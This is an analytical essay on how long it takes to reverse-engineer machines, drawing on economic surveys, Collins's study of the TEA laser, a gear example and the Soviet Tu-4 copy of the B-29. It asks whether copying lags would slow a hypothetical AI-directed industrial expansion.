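# How long it takes to copy a machine, and whether that limits AI-directed production

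## What counts as copying and how its speed is measured

Reverse engineering means working out from a finished object how to make another like it. Manufacturers do this with rivals' products, armed forces with weapons they have captured or bought, and engineers with spare parts that nobody sells any more. The best-known large example is the Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the American B-29 bomber. Some copies have taken months and others many years, and some attempts have produced nothing usable.

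Suppose AI systems came to direct factories, machine tools and workers, and set out to raise industrial output very fast. They would need machines that other people designed, and the makers of those machines might refuse to help. If copying such a machine takes years however hard the copiers work, the expansion may have to wait for years as well. There are many historical cases to check this against, but they are hard to compare because the copiers got very different amounts of help and because writers count the copying as finished at different points.

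### Definitions

Definitions of reverse engineering vary by field. In a 1974 trade-secrets case, the US Supreme Court described it as "starting with the known product and working backward to divine the process" behind it. Samuelson and Scotchmer (2002) quote the Court in *The Law and Economics of Reverse Engineering* but prefer to define it more broadly as extracting know-how from any human-made object. In *Buy, Build, or Steal*, a study of how China acquired its fighter aircraft, Saunders and Wiseman (2011) also include taking a weapon apart just to learn how to defeat it.

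These definitions are too broad for a question about output, because they include learning enough about a radar to jam it, which produces no radars. The U.S. Army's *MIL-HDBK-115A*, a handbook on copying spare parts, has a narrower definition that fits better: duplicating an item, in function and dimensions, by examining and measuring existing examples.

In technology transfer, by contrast, the maker supplies drawings, training, tooling or parts, usually under a contract. Copying lag is the time from the order to copy until a stated milestone, so a lag means very little unless the milestone is named.

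The difference between copying and transfer matters because an object holds only part of what its maker knows. Samuelson and Scotchmer write that much of the know-how behind manufactured goods stays in the factory when the product goes to market. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) found slight evidence of this in a survey of American research executives across 130 lines of business. On a scale from one (not at all effective) to seven (very effective), the executives rated reverse engineering at 4.83 as a way to learn about a rival's new products and 4.07 as a way to learn about a rival's new manufacturing processes.

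### How much help the copier gets

At one end of the scale is artifact-only copying, in which the copier has the object and nothing from its maker. The U.S. Army has rules, written for legal reasons, that come close to defining these conditions. The engineers may see the part and public data, but none of them may have worked for the manufacturer recently, and nobody doing the work may visit the plant. They can still consult published manuals, catalogues and military standards, so even artifact-only copying can draw on information that any engineer can look up.

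Incomplete or stolen documents help less than one might expect. Saunders and Wiseman point out that a country can have a blueprint and still fail to reproduce the design, and that espionage yields haphazard material that can lead an aircraft industry into unproductive work.

Former employees of the original maker bring tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain by practice and that drawings and manuals do not fully record. Lawyers take the hiring of even one such person seriously. IPWatchdog's *The Art of Reverse Engineering* (2017) describes a company that hired a competitor's engineer and then reconsidered. To guard against a later claim, the company abandoned its internal project and gave the job to an outside team that had only the product to work from.

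Further along, the copier buys the parts it cannot make and builds the rest. At the far end is full technology transfer, which varies widely. Under what Saunders and Wiseman call coproduction, a licensee may only assemble imported kits, or may receive blueprints, machines and enough technical assistance to build complete aircraft from scratch, and both are called "licensed" production.

Firms can learn more by studying a product themselves than by getting help from its maker. The executives surveyed by Levin and colleagues rated reverse engineering above both licensing (4.62) and hiring a rival's research staff (4.08) as a way to learn about new products. They rated doing their own research highest, at 5.00. These were established firms with their own skills and suppliers, which is probably why they could learn so much from examining a product. A country building its first aircraft factory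 might well rank the options differently.

### Why most famous copies are mixtures

A copier in a hurry uses any help available. The U.S. Army tells its personnel to exhaust every other way of getting the data before they reverse-engineer anything, and a government that badly wants a weapon has even less reason to rely on reverse engineering alone.

Some parts of a large machine are also much harder to copy than others, and the copier can treat each one differently. China's J-11B fighter grew out of licensed production and reverse engineering of the Russian Su-27. According to Saunders and Wiseman, it still relied on imported Russian engines in 2011. Whether China had copied the Su-27 by then depends on whether one counts the engine.

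The amount of help can also change partway through. Soviet assistance built up China's aircraft industry in the 1950s and stopped after the two countries fell out in 1960. Chinese engineers kept producing the Soviet designs and used reverse engineering to fill the gaps in their technical information. Help can also increase. Samuelson and Scotchmer note that an original maker may become more willing to sell a licence once it sees a competitor getting close, and that the competitor may want one if it still can't work out the fine details.

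For these reasons, a programme's dates show only how long copying took with the help it had. If a programme took four years with bought engines and a half-complete set of drawings, we can't tell from that how long the same engineers would have needed with the object alone, and usually nobody tested this.

### Where to stop the clock

Copying a machine starts with measuring its parts, moves on to materials and manufacturing processes, and ends with testing. A writer can measure the time taken to reach any of several points in that sequence.

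| Milestone | What the copier has by then | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Complete drawings | A full description of the parts | Any proof that a machine built from it works |
| First working copy | One machine that performs its basic function, such as a first flight | A way to make the machine repeatedly |
| Series production | Repeated manufacture for users | Reliability and volume |
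| Reliable service | Machines that users can depend on | Volume |
| Output equal to the original's | As many machines a year as the original maker built | Possibly the newer model that the maker has since brought out |

How long a machine took to copy depends on which milestone counts as success. Suppose engineers copying an aircraft finish the drawings in ten months, fly the first copy after two years, start series production after three and get the aircraft into dependable service after five, but their factories never match the original maker's output. A historian could accurately say the copy took two years or five, and a planner who needed the volume could say it failed.

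The late milestones can take a lot of effort. Engineers who built the F-117, an American stealth aircraft, estimated that the last 10 percent of the work accounted for 40 percent of the project's cost, according to an article in The Washington Post. Because that figure measures the cost of an original design, it is only weak evidence of how long copiers need.

Some of the wait for reliable service is not due to copying. Saunders and Wiseman estimate that a country buying a new fighter, rather than copying one, may need four to five years from signing the deal until its first unit is ready to operate the aircraft. If a copied fighter reached the same point eight years after the order, only three or four of those years should be attributed to copying.

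Economists who study imitation between firms have had to choose both ends of the clock, and they have chosen differently:

- Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, reports on 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. His clock started when the imitator began its applied research and stopped when the imitation went on sale. Imitation took on average 0.70 of the time that the original innovation had taken. The spread was enormous: for about half of the products the ratio was either below 0.40 or above 1.00, so some imitators needed longer than the inventors had.
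- Levin and colleagues asked how long a firm would need to duplicate a competitor's innovation and have a significant impact on the market. For a major unpatented product, the median answer was one to three years in 89 of 129 lines of business and under a year in 25.
- Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, started the clock when the original went on sale and stopped it when competitors began to enter the market. Across 46 major products the average fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for innovations of 1967–86.

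Competitors may not have been trying to copy for much of the 33 years, so that figure may overstate the time engineers once needed to copy a product. Scherer (2015) notes that would-be imitators need time just to recognise what an innovation is good for, before starting development work that may take even longer. For a new airliner, he adds, that work can take as long as it took the first maker. Copying lag starts with the order, so it excludes the time for recognition.

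### The imitation bound

With these terms in hand, the worry about AI-directed industry can take the form of an argument, the imitation bound.

1. The expansion needs a machine that its directors cannot yet make and cannot buy in sufficient numbers.
2. The maker of the machine gives no help, so the engineers have to work from finished examples.
3. Getting from a finished example to series production takes at least some time *L*, however capable the engineers are.
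4. Output that depends on the copies cannot start to grow before series production of the copies begins.
5. Therefore that output cannot start to grow until at least *L* after the order to copy.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. The bound doesn't apply to someone who can buy the machine, obtain a licence or the right former employees, or design a different machine for the same job. The premise that series production takes at least *L* is the main empirical one, and the historical cases have to support it. The link between series production and growth in output is nearly true by definition, except that copiers can meanwhile keep using machines they have already bought or captured.

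An expansion would presumably need many kinds of machine. Separate teams could copy them at the same time, and the delay would then equal the longest single lag. The lags add up only where one copy depends on another, as when engineers must copy a forging press before they can forge the parts of the next machine.

### Delay and growth rate

The imitation bound concerns a starting date. It leaves open how fast output grows afterwards, and people can easily slide from one to the other. Suppose that series production begins after a lag *L* and that output then doubles every *d* years. The time *T* until output has grown by a factor *F* is

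*T* = *L* + *d* × log₂ *F*

A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings. With a two-year lag and a doubling every year, it takes about twelve years, and the lag is a sixth of that time. With the same lag and a doubling every month, it takes a little under three years, and the lag is about 70 percent of that time. Two people can therefore agree about how long copying takes but disagree about whether it matters, because one expects ordinary industrial growth and the other expects explosive growth. At either doubling rate, cutting the lag by a year brings the thousandfold increase forward by exactly a year.

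The formula is crude. A real production ramp (the rise in monthly or yearly output once series production has begun) does not follow a clean exponential. The two terms are also not fully independent. While engineers are still testing, others can train workers and build up the supplier base (the firms and plants able to make the necessary materials, parts and tools), so a long lag, if used well, might lead to a steeper ramp.

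Still, in practice a shorter delay does not always bring faster growth. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, traced the spread of technologies between countries over two centuries. Poor countries' delays in first adopting a technology converged with those of rich countries, while the gap in how intensively they used it widened. They attribute a significant part of the nineteenth century's divergence in incomes to the delays, and the twentieth century's to intensity of use. These delays are not copying lags, because a country can adopt a technology by buying it.

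### What a past case can prove

If a machine took two years to copy, then two years was enough for that machine with those engineers and that much help and money, but eighteen months might also have been enough. A historical case therefore gives only an upper bound on the shortest possible lag, while the imitation bound requires a lower one.

A minimum time is harder to establish. The best evidence for one is a wait that extra talent cannot remove. If a safety rule requires a thousand hours of running on a single engine, for example, the test takes about six weeks even if the engine never stops, no matter who is in charge. A series of urgent, well-funded attempts that all took about equally long would be weaker evidence, because those copiers may all have shared a limitation, such as a shortage of skilled draughtsmen, that later ones would not have.

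Old cases could overstate or understate how long copying takes now. Samuelson and Scotchmer observe that advances in technology typically make rediscovery cheaper, and the shrinking intervals that Agarwal and Gort found are consistent with this. But *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018), by Andrea and Mauro Gilli, argues that growing complexity has made advanced weapons harder to imitate.

Researchers mostly see the copying projects that worked, because an abandoned project leaves no product and often no published history. In Mansfield's sample of 48 products, 14 had not yet been imitated. Dropping them would have left only products that somebody had copied, so he used detailed estimates from the innovating firms, which kept the hard cases in the sample but involved some guesswork. Levin and colleagues let their respondents answer that nobody could duplicate an innovation in time, and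 for major patented products that was the median answer in 9 of 129 lines of business. Their respondents also thought that few firms could duplicate a major innovation, typically three to five, so a quick copy by one of those firms is weak evidence about what others could do.

Missing failures make copying look faster and surer than it is, but other gaps in the record make it look slower and less certain. Firms that successfully reverse-engineer a product tend to keep what they learn to themselves, and military scholars are drawn to the most difficult machines. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) raises this second point against the Gillis, arguing that much of the spread of weapons that worries governments involves things considerably easier to master than a stealth fighter, including cruise and ballistic missiles. The average lag in a list of famous copies will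 be longer if the list has more jet aircraft than simple firearms.

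## The four stages of copying a machine

The copying lag covers four stages of work, some much easier to speed up than others. In the geometry stage, engineers measure the parts and turn the measurements into drawings or computer models. In the materials stage, they identify what each part is made of and obtain the same material or a substitute. In the process stage, they find and master the manufacturing steps that give the parts their properties. In the qualification stage, they test until they have shown that the copy is safe, reliable and repeatable.

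| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Finished examples of the machine | Drawings or models, with tolerances | Parts that match the drawings but jam or leak once assembled |
| Materials | Samples cut from the parts | A specification, and a supply of material that meets it | An alloy that nobody within reach can supply, or a substitute that is too weak |
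| Process | Drawings, material, machine tools and workers | Instructions and trained people that reliably produce good parts | Parts that look right but crack early, or a heap of scrap |
| Qualification | Parts and complete copies from the production line | Test results good enough to justify putting the machine into service | Breakdowns that send the engineers back to an earlier stage |

### The stages in a single gear

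The teeth of a steel gear in a truck's gearbox need a hard surface, to resist wear, and a softer, tougher core, so that they don't snap. Manufacturers often achieve this by case hardening. They heat the gear for hours in a carbon-rich gas until carbon soaks into the surface, quench it in oil, and then reheat it gently.

Measuring the gear's shape is the easy part. An engineer can do it in a day with a coordinate measuring machine, which touches a part with a probe and records where each point lies. This gives the dimensions of one gear, which may be worn, but not the tolerances. Tolerances are how far each dimension can stray before the gear stops working properly, and the engineer has to work them out from other specimens or from an understanding of what the gear does. The gearbox will be noisy and wear out early if they are too loose, and the factory will throw away good gears if they are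 too tight.

With a spectrometer, the copier can identify the elements in the steel within minutes. It is harder to tell how free the steel must be of the tiny non-metallic specks where fatigue cracks often start. Their number depends on how the steelworks melted and refined the metal. The copier then has to obtain the steel. Gear steels are mostly standard grades, so this may only require ordering from a supplier, but the alloys in a jet engine's turbine are much harder to obtain. A substitute steel may need thicker gear teeth or a different heat treatment, in which case some of the drawings also have to change.

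A metallurgist can tell how far the carbon went in during heat treatment by cutting the gear open and testing the hardness at each depth. But a short time in a hotter furnace and a long time in a cooler one can give similar depths, and the finished gear doesn't show which the maker used. Quenching also distorts the gear slightly, so makers cut the teeth to a slightly different shape beforehand or leave extra metal to grind off afterwards. A copier who cuts the teeth to the finished gear's measured shape and then hardens them will end up with a different shape.

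Engineers have to measure a gear's fatigue life by running gears under load until they break or have lasted long enough, because inspection can't reveal it. At 1,500 revolutions a minute each tooth takes the load 90,000 times an hour, so ten million loadings take about 111 hours. If the gear has to last 5,000 hours in service, a full-length test at that speed takes almost seven months. Engineers can shorten the test by overloading the teeth, but an overloaded gear may fail differently from one in ordinary use.

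The engineers also need to test more than one gear, because fatigue life varies from gear to gear. If a fraction *R* of all the gears would survive the test, the chance that *n* tested gears all survive is *R*ⁿ. To be 90 percent confident that at least 90 percent of gears would survive, the engineers need to test 22 gears without a failure. To be equally confident that at least 99 percent would survive, they need to test 230 without a failure. With enough test rigs they could run all 230 at once, but the full-length test would still take seven months.

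### Adding up the stages

Suppose the clock stops at the end of qualification. If the stages run one after another, the copying lag *L* is the sum of the time spent on geometry (*G*), materials (*M*), process (*P*) and qualification (*Q*):

*L* = *G* + *M* + *P* + *Q*

As an invented example, let geometry take 6 months, materials 6, process 8 and qualification 4, for a total of 24. If new measuring equipment makes the geometry stage 100 times faster, that stage shrinks from six months to about two days, and the lag is still about 18 months. Even instant measurement would remove only a quarter of the original lag. More generally, if a stage takes up a fraction *f* of the lag and becomes *s* times faster, the new lag is

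*L* × (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

Computer engineers use the same arithmetic, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a whole program runs when they speed up one part of it.

In practice the stages overlap, and the lag is the length of the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. A metallurgist can start analysing samples on the day the machine arrives, without waiting for drawings. If geometry and materials run side by side in the invented example, the longest chain is 6 + 8 + 4 months, or 18. Making the geometry stage 100 times faster then saves no time, because the process stage can't start until the materials stage is done, but cutting a month from qualification would shorten the lag by a month.

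Failed tests make the sums worse. Take the 24-month version again, and suppose the copy has an even chance of passing each round of tests. Each failure costs two months of changes to the process and four more months of testing. On average there will be one failure before a pass, so the expected lag rises to 30 months. (Engineers should get better with each attempt, so a constant even chance is probably too gloomy after the first failure or two.)

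A complete machine is also not ready for service until the part that takes longest to copy is ready. A gearbox with forty good gears and one that keeps cracking is not ready. A first working copy can come much earlier, because engineers building a single machine by hand can pick the few good parts out of a bad batch.

### What the laser builders could not learn from paper

In the process stage, people have to acquire tacit knowledge as well as find the right settings. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) traced how British laboratories learned to build a new kind of gas laser, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure (TEA) laser. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The laser was small and fairly cheap, and its equipment cost perhaps £500 to £2,000. Someone who had already built one of the simpler type could build another in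 a few days.

In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped pass the technique to Britain. Nobody he spoke to had managed to build one from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned people with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with them. In two cases, people said they had failed to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built a laser. Another British group built what seemed to them an exact copy of a working laser. It didn't work, they couldn't explain why, and they gave up.

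Copying was hard partly because the successful builders did not know which details mattered. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory needed earlier experience to see that another group's laser worked because of its transformer's inductance, which people at the time thought unimportant. The exact shape of the electrodes, however, mattered less than builders were led to believe. The laboratory that had developed one design passed on equations for the shape and the impression that builders had to machine it very precisely. One British laboratory could not do this. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins estimates that if the laboratories had talked to each other, it would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

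The study is weaker evidence about copying machines than it might seem. The laboratories were competing, and several scientists admitted they answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything, so some of the missing knowledge was secret rather than tacit. Collins himself thought this field probably suited his point unusually well. The British scientists mostly saw other people's lasers on visits. Engineers with a laser of their own to take apart could have measured the transformer at leisure, though they would have needed a reason to think it mattered.

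MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied the idea to a much larger technology, nuclear weapons, in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They concluded from the history of the weapons' development and spread, and from designers' recollections, that tacit knowledge is crucial to the design work. They argue that if this work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, the weapons would be uninvented in an important though qualified sense, and developing them again would partly mean reinventing them. According to an article in The Independent that explained the argument to general readers, reinvention would be possible but much harder than people commonly suppose.

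### Writing it down or finding it again

A critic can reply that tacit knowledge is often knowledge that nobody has troubled to write down. The definition that Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* takes from Spinardi and MacKenzie allows for this, because it covers knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". By the time Collins published, a much more detailed article on the TEA laser had appeared, with scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. An American laboratory was trying to build a laser from it, although its staff first telephoned the writers to check the tolerances. Collins's later study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), examined a Russian measurement of how slowly a vibrating sapphire crystal loses energy, which scientists elsewhere had needed years to repeat. He suggested that adding a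 little more information to experimental reports would help others reproduce such findings.

People can also work out for themselves what nobody tells them. Collins accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the TEA laser without reading anything about it, and noted that one British and one French laboratory had been at most six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced type.

Both points seem right, but writing things down doesn't help much in artifact-only copying, because the people who could do the writing work for the original maker. The copier can always rediscover what they know, but that takes trials. Suppose the heat treatment of the gear has five settings that matter, such as furnace temperature and quenching speed, and the engineers want to try three values of each. That makes 243 combinations. At two days per trial, trying them all takes 486 days with one furnace,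 or about seven weeks with ten. A competent metallurgist with textbooks would need to try far fewer. But if the difference between a good setting and a bad one shows up only in a 111-hour fatigue test, each trial takes almost a week instead of two days.

On this view, tacit knowledge lengthens the process stage but does not make copying impossible. The added time depends on how many trials the engineers need, how many they can run at once, and how long each takes to produce a result. None of the studies of tacit knowledge gives a figure for lasers or warheads that would also apply to gears.

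### What imitation costs firms

Economists have measured how long imitation takes and what it costs, without dividing the work into stages. The 1981 study of 48 new products by Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, whose figures on time were given earlier, also measured cost. Costs included everything from applied research to building the plant and starting up manufacturing and marketing. On average, an imitation cost 65% as much as the original innovation. The figure was below 40% or above 90% for about half of the products, and for about one in seven the imitator had to spend at least as much as the innovator. In many of those cases the innovator was ahead in its field, often because long experience with related products had given it know-how that patents do not disclose. This is perhaps the best evidence from ordinary industry that the need to acquire tacit knowledge can eliminate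 an imitator's savings.

Products that cost more to imitate also tended to take longer to imitate. A survey of Swiss firms, *Innovation Versus Imitation* (1991), also found that cost and time rose together. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, traced much of the variation in cost to factors including the share of the innovator's spending that went to research and whether the product was a drug that needed regulatory approval. This fits the four-stage model, in which the imitator's savings depend on the kinds of work the product requires.

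Rivals usually find out how a product works long before they can compete with it. In a separate 1985 study of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that the detailed nature and operation of a new product or process generally leaked out within about a year. News of a decision to develop one reached rivals in about 12 to 18 months. *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System* (Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen, 2021) put similar questions to firms in Flanders. Interviewees could easily say whether information had leaked but found it difficult to say how fast, even roughly, so Mansfield's respondents may have been guessing too. Citation data don't rely on memory, and they suggest slower diffusion. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* puts the most frequent lag between firms at 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. But a firm can know about a rival's work long before publishing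 anything that cites it.

Making a competing product takes longer than learning how the original works. In a survey by Levin and colleagues, the usual time to duplicate a major unpatented product was one to three years. They also asked about typical innovations and about cost.

| Duplicating an unpatented new product | Major innovation | Typical innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Time: under 6 months | 3 | 18 |
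| Time: 6 months to 1 year | 22 | 67 |
| Time: 1 to 3 years | 89 | 39 |
| Time: over 3 years, or not possible in time | 15 | 5 |
| Cost: up to half of the innovator's R&D cost | 18 | 67 |
| Cost: 51 to 75 percent | 58 | 40 |
| Cost: 76 to 100 percent | 40 | 15 |
| Cost: over 100 percent, or not possible in time | 11 | 5 |

Each entry is the number of lines of business whose median answer fell in that category, out of 129 for time and 127 for cost. A major innovation typically cost more than half as much to duplicate as it had cost to develop. New manufacturing processes took slightly longer to duplicate than new products. For major unpatented processes, the median answer was more than three years or "not possible" in 23 lines of business, compared with 15 for products. One would expect this if the factory contains knowledge that the product does not, but the difference is small.

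The survey by Levin and colleagues found a few industries where patents gave little protection but duplication was still very expensive, including "speed changers, drives, and gears," guided missiles, and electric welding equipment. They suppose that these products are complex enough to make reverse engineering costly even without patents. This agrees with the account of the gear above, but it is weak support, because answers about cost varied so much within each industry that the differences between industries were not statistically significant at the 1 percent level. The differences in time were significant for every category except typical patented processes.

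Zvi Griliches, an economist who commented on the survey when it appeared, doubted that one executive's five on a seven-point scale meant the same as another's. This objection applies less to the questions about duplication, which executives answered in months, years and percentages. Their answers are still estimates of what is usual in an industry, and nobody checked them against project records.

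### Commercial imitation and artifact-only copying

A firm that imitates a rival's product usually has more information than the product itself provides. In *The Sources of Innovation*, von Hippel (1988) explains that engineers often can't find specialised know-how in publications, and that the people most likely to have it are engineers at competing firms who make similar products. Engineers therefore have a strong incentive to ask their counterparts at rival firms. In artifact-only copying nobody can ask them, so the commercial figures probably understate how long such copying would take.

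Other features of commercial imitation make it slower. Imitators have to work around patents. According to Mansfield, patents added a median of 11 percent to the cost of imitating patented products, and about 30 percent for prescription drugs. The market impact that Levin and colleagues asked about also includes finding customers. They asked about market impact because there was evidence that firms in some industries could copy faster by spending more. A firm has no reason to pay for the fastest copy if a slower one is more profitable, while a government at war may pay almost anything.

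The imitator may also be making a competing product rather than a copy. That product has to do the same job for the customer, but its designers can choose a shape, material or process that their own factory already handles well. Engineers making a spare gear for an existing gearbox have much less freedom.

For these reasons the commercial figures are neither an upper nor a lower limit on artifact-only copying. They are most useful as a guide to what an established firm can do in its own field. A firm that already makes gears can copy a rival's gear using furnaces it has run for years and steel from its usual supplier. Copiers who have to build the furnaces, train the operators and find a steelworks would need to add the time those steps take to the commercial figure.

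## The Soviet copy of the B-29 bomber

People often cite the Soviet copy of the B-29, the heaviest and most complicated American bomber of the Second World War, to show that copying can be fast. Soviet engineers flew their copy, the Tu-4, less than two years after Stalin ordered it, but the Soviet air force waited almost three years for the first one it would accept and about four for a force it could use. The engineers also saved time by not copying some of the hardest parts, including most of the engine.

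### Three bombers and an order

The Soviet Union stayed neutral towards Japan until August 1945, so it interned American bombers that landed on its territory after raids on Japanese targets. One B-29 landed at Vladivostok in July 1944 and two more followed in November. A fourth crashed, and the Soviets salvaged parts from the wreck. Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R.* reports that Stalin had already asked for B-29s three times under Lend-Lease, the American programme of wartime supplies, and Washington had refused each time. Much of that account comes from Leonid Kerber, an engineer who worked with the designer Andrei Tupolev.

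Naval pilots and technicians studied the first aircraft for a few weeks with an English dictionary, relabelled its switches, and flew it in January 1945. On 22 June, almost eleven months after the Soviets acquired their first B-29, Stalin ordered Tupolev to build an exact copy and cancelled Tupolev's own long-range bomber, Samolet 64. The Soviets seem to have spent those months learning to fly the B-29 rather than drawing its parts.

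Tupolev thought the project foolhardy and believed Samolet 64 could be the better aircraft. Stalin wanted an exact copy because one change would lead to others, and arguing over each would slow the work. Duffy and Kandalov (1996) write in *Tupolev* that the designer asked for at least three years. Stalin wanted the first aircraft to fly in the air parade of August 1947, just over two years away.

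Tupolev's team took one bomber apart in a Moscow hangar, grounded the second as a reference, and kept the third flying.

| Milestone | Date | Months after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Kazan factory receives the manufacturing drawings | April 1946 | About 10 |
| Factory completes the first aircraft | 28 February 1947 | 20 |
| First flight | 19 May 1947 | 23 |
| Air force accepts its first aircraft | 31 March 1948 | 33 |
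| Tu-4 force becomes fully operational | Mid-1949 | About 48 |

The dates for the drawings and the first completed aircraft come from Nuclear Companion, a website on the history of nuclear weapons. The last date comes from *An American in Moscow*, a two-part article published by Ingenium, Canada's national science museums.

Whether the programme ran on time depends on the deadline. Smithsonian magazine describes the first batch as on schedule, and three Tu-4s flew in the August parade. But *История отечественной авиапромышленности* (Засыпкин, Костырченко and colleagues, 2011), a history of the Soviet aircraft industry based on archives, found that the original order had called for an aircraft ready for testing by June 1946, which made the first flight almost a year late. Tupolev's estimate of three years was nearly right for the first aircraft the air force would accept.

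### A thousand draughtsmen

The dismantling teams measured, photographed and numbered about 105,000 parts. A thousand draughtsmen then made 40,000 detailed drawings. Some accounts mistakenly report 105,000 drawings, but CBS News' *'Piece By Piece'*, a report on the research behind the Smithsonian article, gives the two figures separately.

If all thousand draughtsmen worked until the drawings reached Kazan, each finished about one drawing a week. That is very slow for drawing alone, so measuring, checking and settling tolerances presumably took much of the time.

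Tupolev drew on 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories, research institutes and other bodies. (Засыпкин and colleagues count a little over 500 factories and institutes, perhaps because they use a narrower definition.) People worked 12 to 14 hours a day, sometimes with one day off a month. For every part on order, a dispatcher filled in four cards so that Tupolev, two ministries and the factory could follow its progress. Each ministry named an official, often a deputy minister, who had to explain any late or faulty part to Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's feared security chief.

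The stages of the work overlapped. While Tupolev's draughtsmen were still drawing, the Kazan factory sent 106 people to Moscow to help prepare drawings and production methods. At the peak, 675 engineers worked on methods and tooling. Meanwhile, the factory created three new workshops, re-equipped 13 others, moved 2,200 pieces of equipment and installed 400 new ones, according to Засыпкин and colleagues. Drawing took at most the first ten of the 33 months before the first acceptance, which limits how much time faster drawing could have saved.

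### Sheet metal, wire and new materials

Boeing had built the B-29 in inches, and Soviet industry worked in millimetres. Much of the aluminium skin was a sixteenth of an inch thick, or 1.5875 mm, and Soviet mills could not roll sheet to that thickness. According to *The first Soviet strategic bomber Tu-4*, an unsigned article in Military Review, the engineers did not just round the figure because strength specialists objected to 1.5 mm and aerodynamics specialists objected to the extra weight at 1.6 mm. The weight objection is hard to believe as it stands, because 1.6 mm is less than 1 percent thicker than the original. The strength objection is more plausible, since 1.5 mm is over 5 percent thinner.

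The engineers eventually chose a thickness for each part, from 0.8 to 1.8 mm, according to the strength it needed. The Tu-4 weighed only about 1 percent more than the B-29. But the engineers had to redo some of Boeing's structural calculations to choose these thicknesses, because measuring a panel does not show how much load it has to carry.

Electrical wire posed the same problem. Rounding up to the nearest Soviet size made the wiring 8 to 10 percent heavier, and rounding down lost too much voltage, so the engineers eventually had factories make wire in the American sizes. Historians disagree about which units Tupolev chose for the project as a whole, probably because the units differed from part to part.

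The materials stage involved hundreds of substances. The government told its institute of aviation materials to study every structural material in the bomber and to order from Soviet factories any they did not yet make. American chemical products, such as plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants, were especially troublesome, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009).

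The planners' attempted purchases show which items worried them. They hoped to get 26 kinds of metal, including 35 tonnes of stainless steel, and 24 kinds of non-metallic material, including 100 tonnes of natural rubber, from the United States. They also wanted 60 types of instrument, radar sets, propellers, bearings, spark plugs and wheels. Relations between the two countries were getting worse, and the Americans set terms that the Soviets could not meet.

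### The equipment inside the aircraft

The B-29's gunners sat in pressurised compartments, away from their guns. Analogue computers let a gunner aim several turrets by remote control and corrected for the distance between the gunner and the guns. A team under I. I. Toropov copied the system, which amazed even Tupolev. Western observers had thought Soviet industry could not build it.

That success was not typical of the equipment. Засыпкин and colleagues name onboard equipment as the main reason the programme fell behind. Soviet industry had little experience making it, and building it took 20 times as much labour as building the instruments of the Pe-8, the Soviet Union's own wartime heavy bomber. The factories could not catch up even though they had top priority. The huge airframes were ready before the equipment that went in them.

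### What they did not copy

For all Stalin's insistence on an exact copy, he allowed several exceptions.

- The engines came from an existing Soviet line. In the 1930s the Soviet Union had made a nine-cylinder American Wright engine under licence, and from 1938 Arkadiy Shvetsov's design bureau developed larger engines from it. An early one failed its tests in 1938. The ASh-73TK, which powered the Tu-4, went into production in 1947. The engineers did copy the B-29's turbochargers, which compress thin air for the engines at high altitude.
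- Soviet cannon replaced the American machine guns.
- The radio was a newer American type, which Soviet engineers knew from the B-25 bombers they had received under Lend-Lease. The air force agreed that it was better but, with Stalin's order in mind, would not give formal consent. It accepted a promise from the design bureau instead.
- The Soviets designed their own version of the device that identifies friendly aircraft, since the American one would have been useless to them.
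- Soviet industry could not at first make the large tyres, so agents went abroad and bought some as war surplus. At least, that is Smithsonian magazine's account. Засыпкин and colleagues write that after the failed purchase everything had to come from Soviet factories. Both could be right if the surplus tyres were a stopgap.

The engine is the most important exception. Shvetsov's bureau had worked on engines of this type for about seven years when Stalin ordered the copy, and the ASh-73TK was still unreliable when it first flew on the Tu-4. If the bureau had had to start in June 1945 with only a Wright engine to take apart, the bomber would almost certainly have flown later. The Tu-4's lag is therefore not the lag for copying a complete B-29. (The Soviets did copy two Rolls-Royce jet engines soon afterwards.)

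The engineers also had some documentation, so even the parts they did copy were not quite copied from the artifact alone. They found several manuals aboard the interned aircraft, and Soviet intelligence had manuals, photographs and stolen technical material on the B-29 by 1942. *Tu-4 BULL*, a Federation of American Scientists page, reports that a Soviet defector later said the country had partial sets of B-29 blueprints in 1943. Nobody seems to have confirmed this. The 40,000 drawings suggest that any blueprints the Soviets had were too incomplete to save much work.

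Boeing gave no help with the B-29, but Soviet engineers had been learning from American manufacturers for more than a decade. A Soviet factory had built the Douglas DC-3 airliner under licence, and Tupolev's deputy for the project, Dmitry Markov, had worked on Soviet versions of an American Vultee aircraft.

### Twenty test aircraft

The first Tu-4 to fly was effectively experimental, even though it came from a production factory. It lacked much of its equipment, and its engines had a service life of only 25 hours, enough for about two 5,000 km flights at a cruising speed of 400 km an hour.

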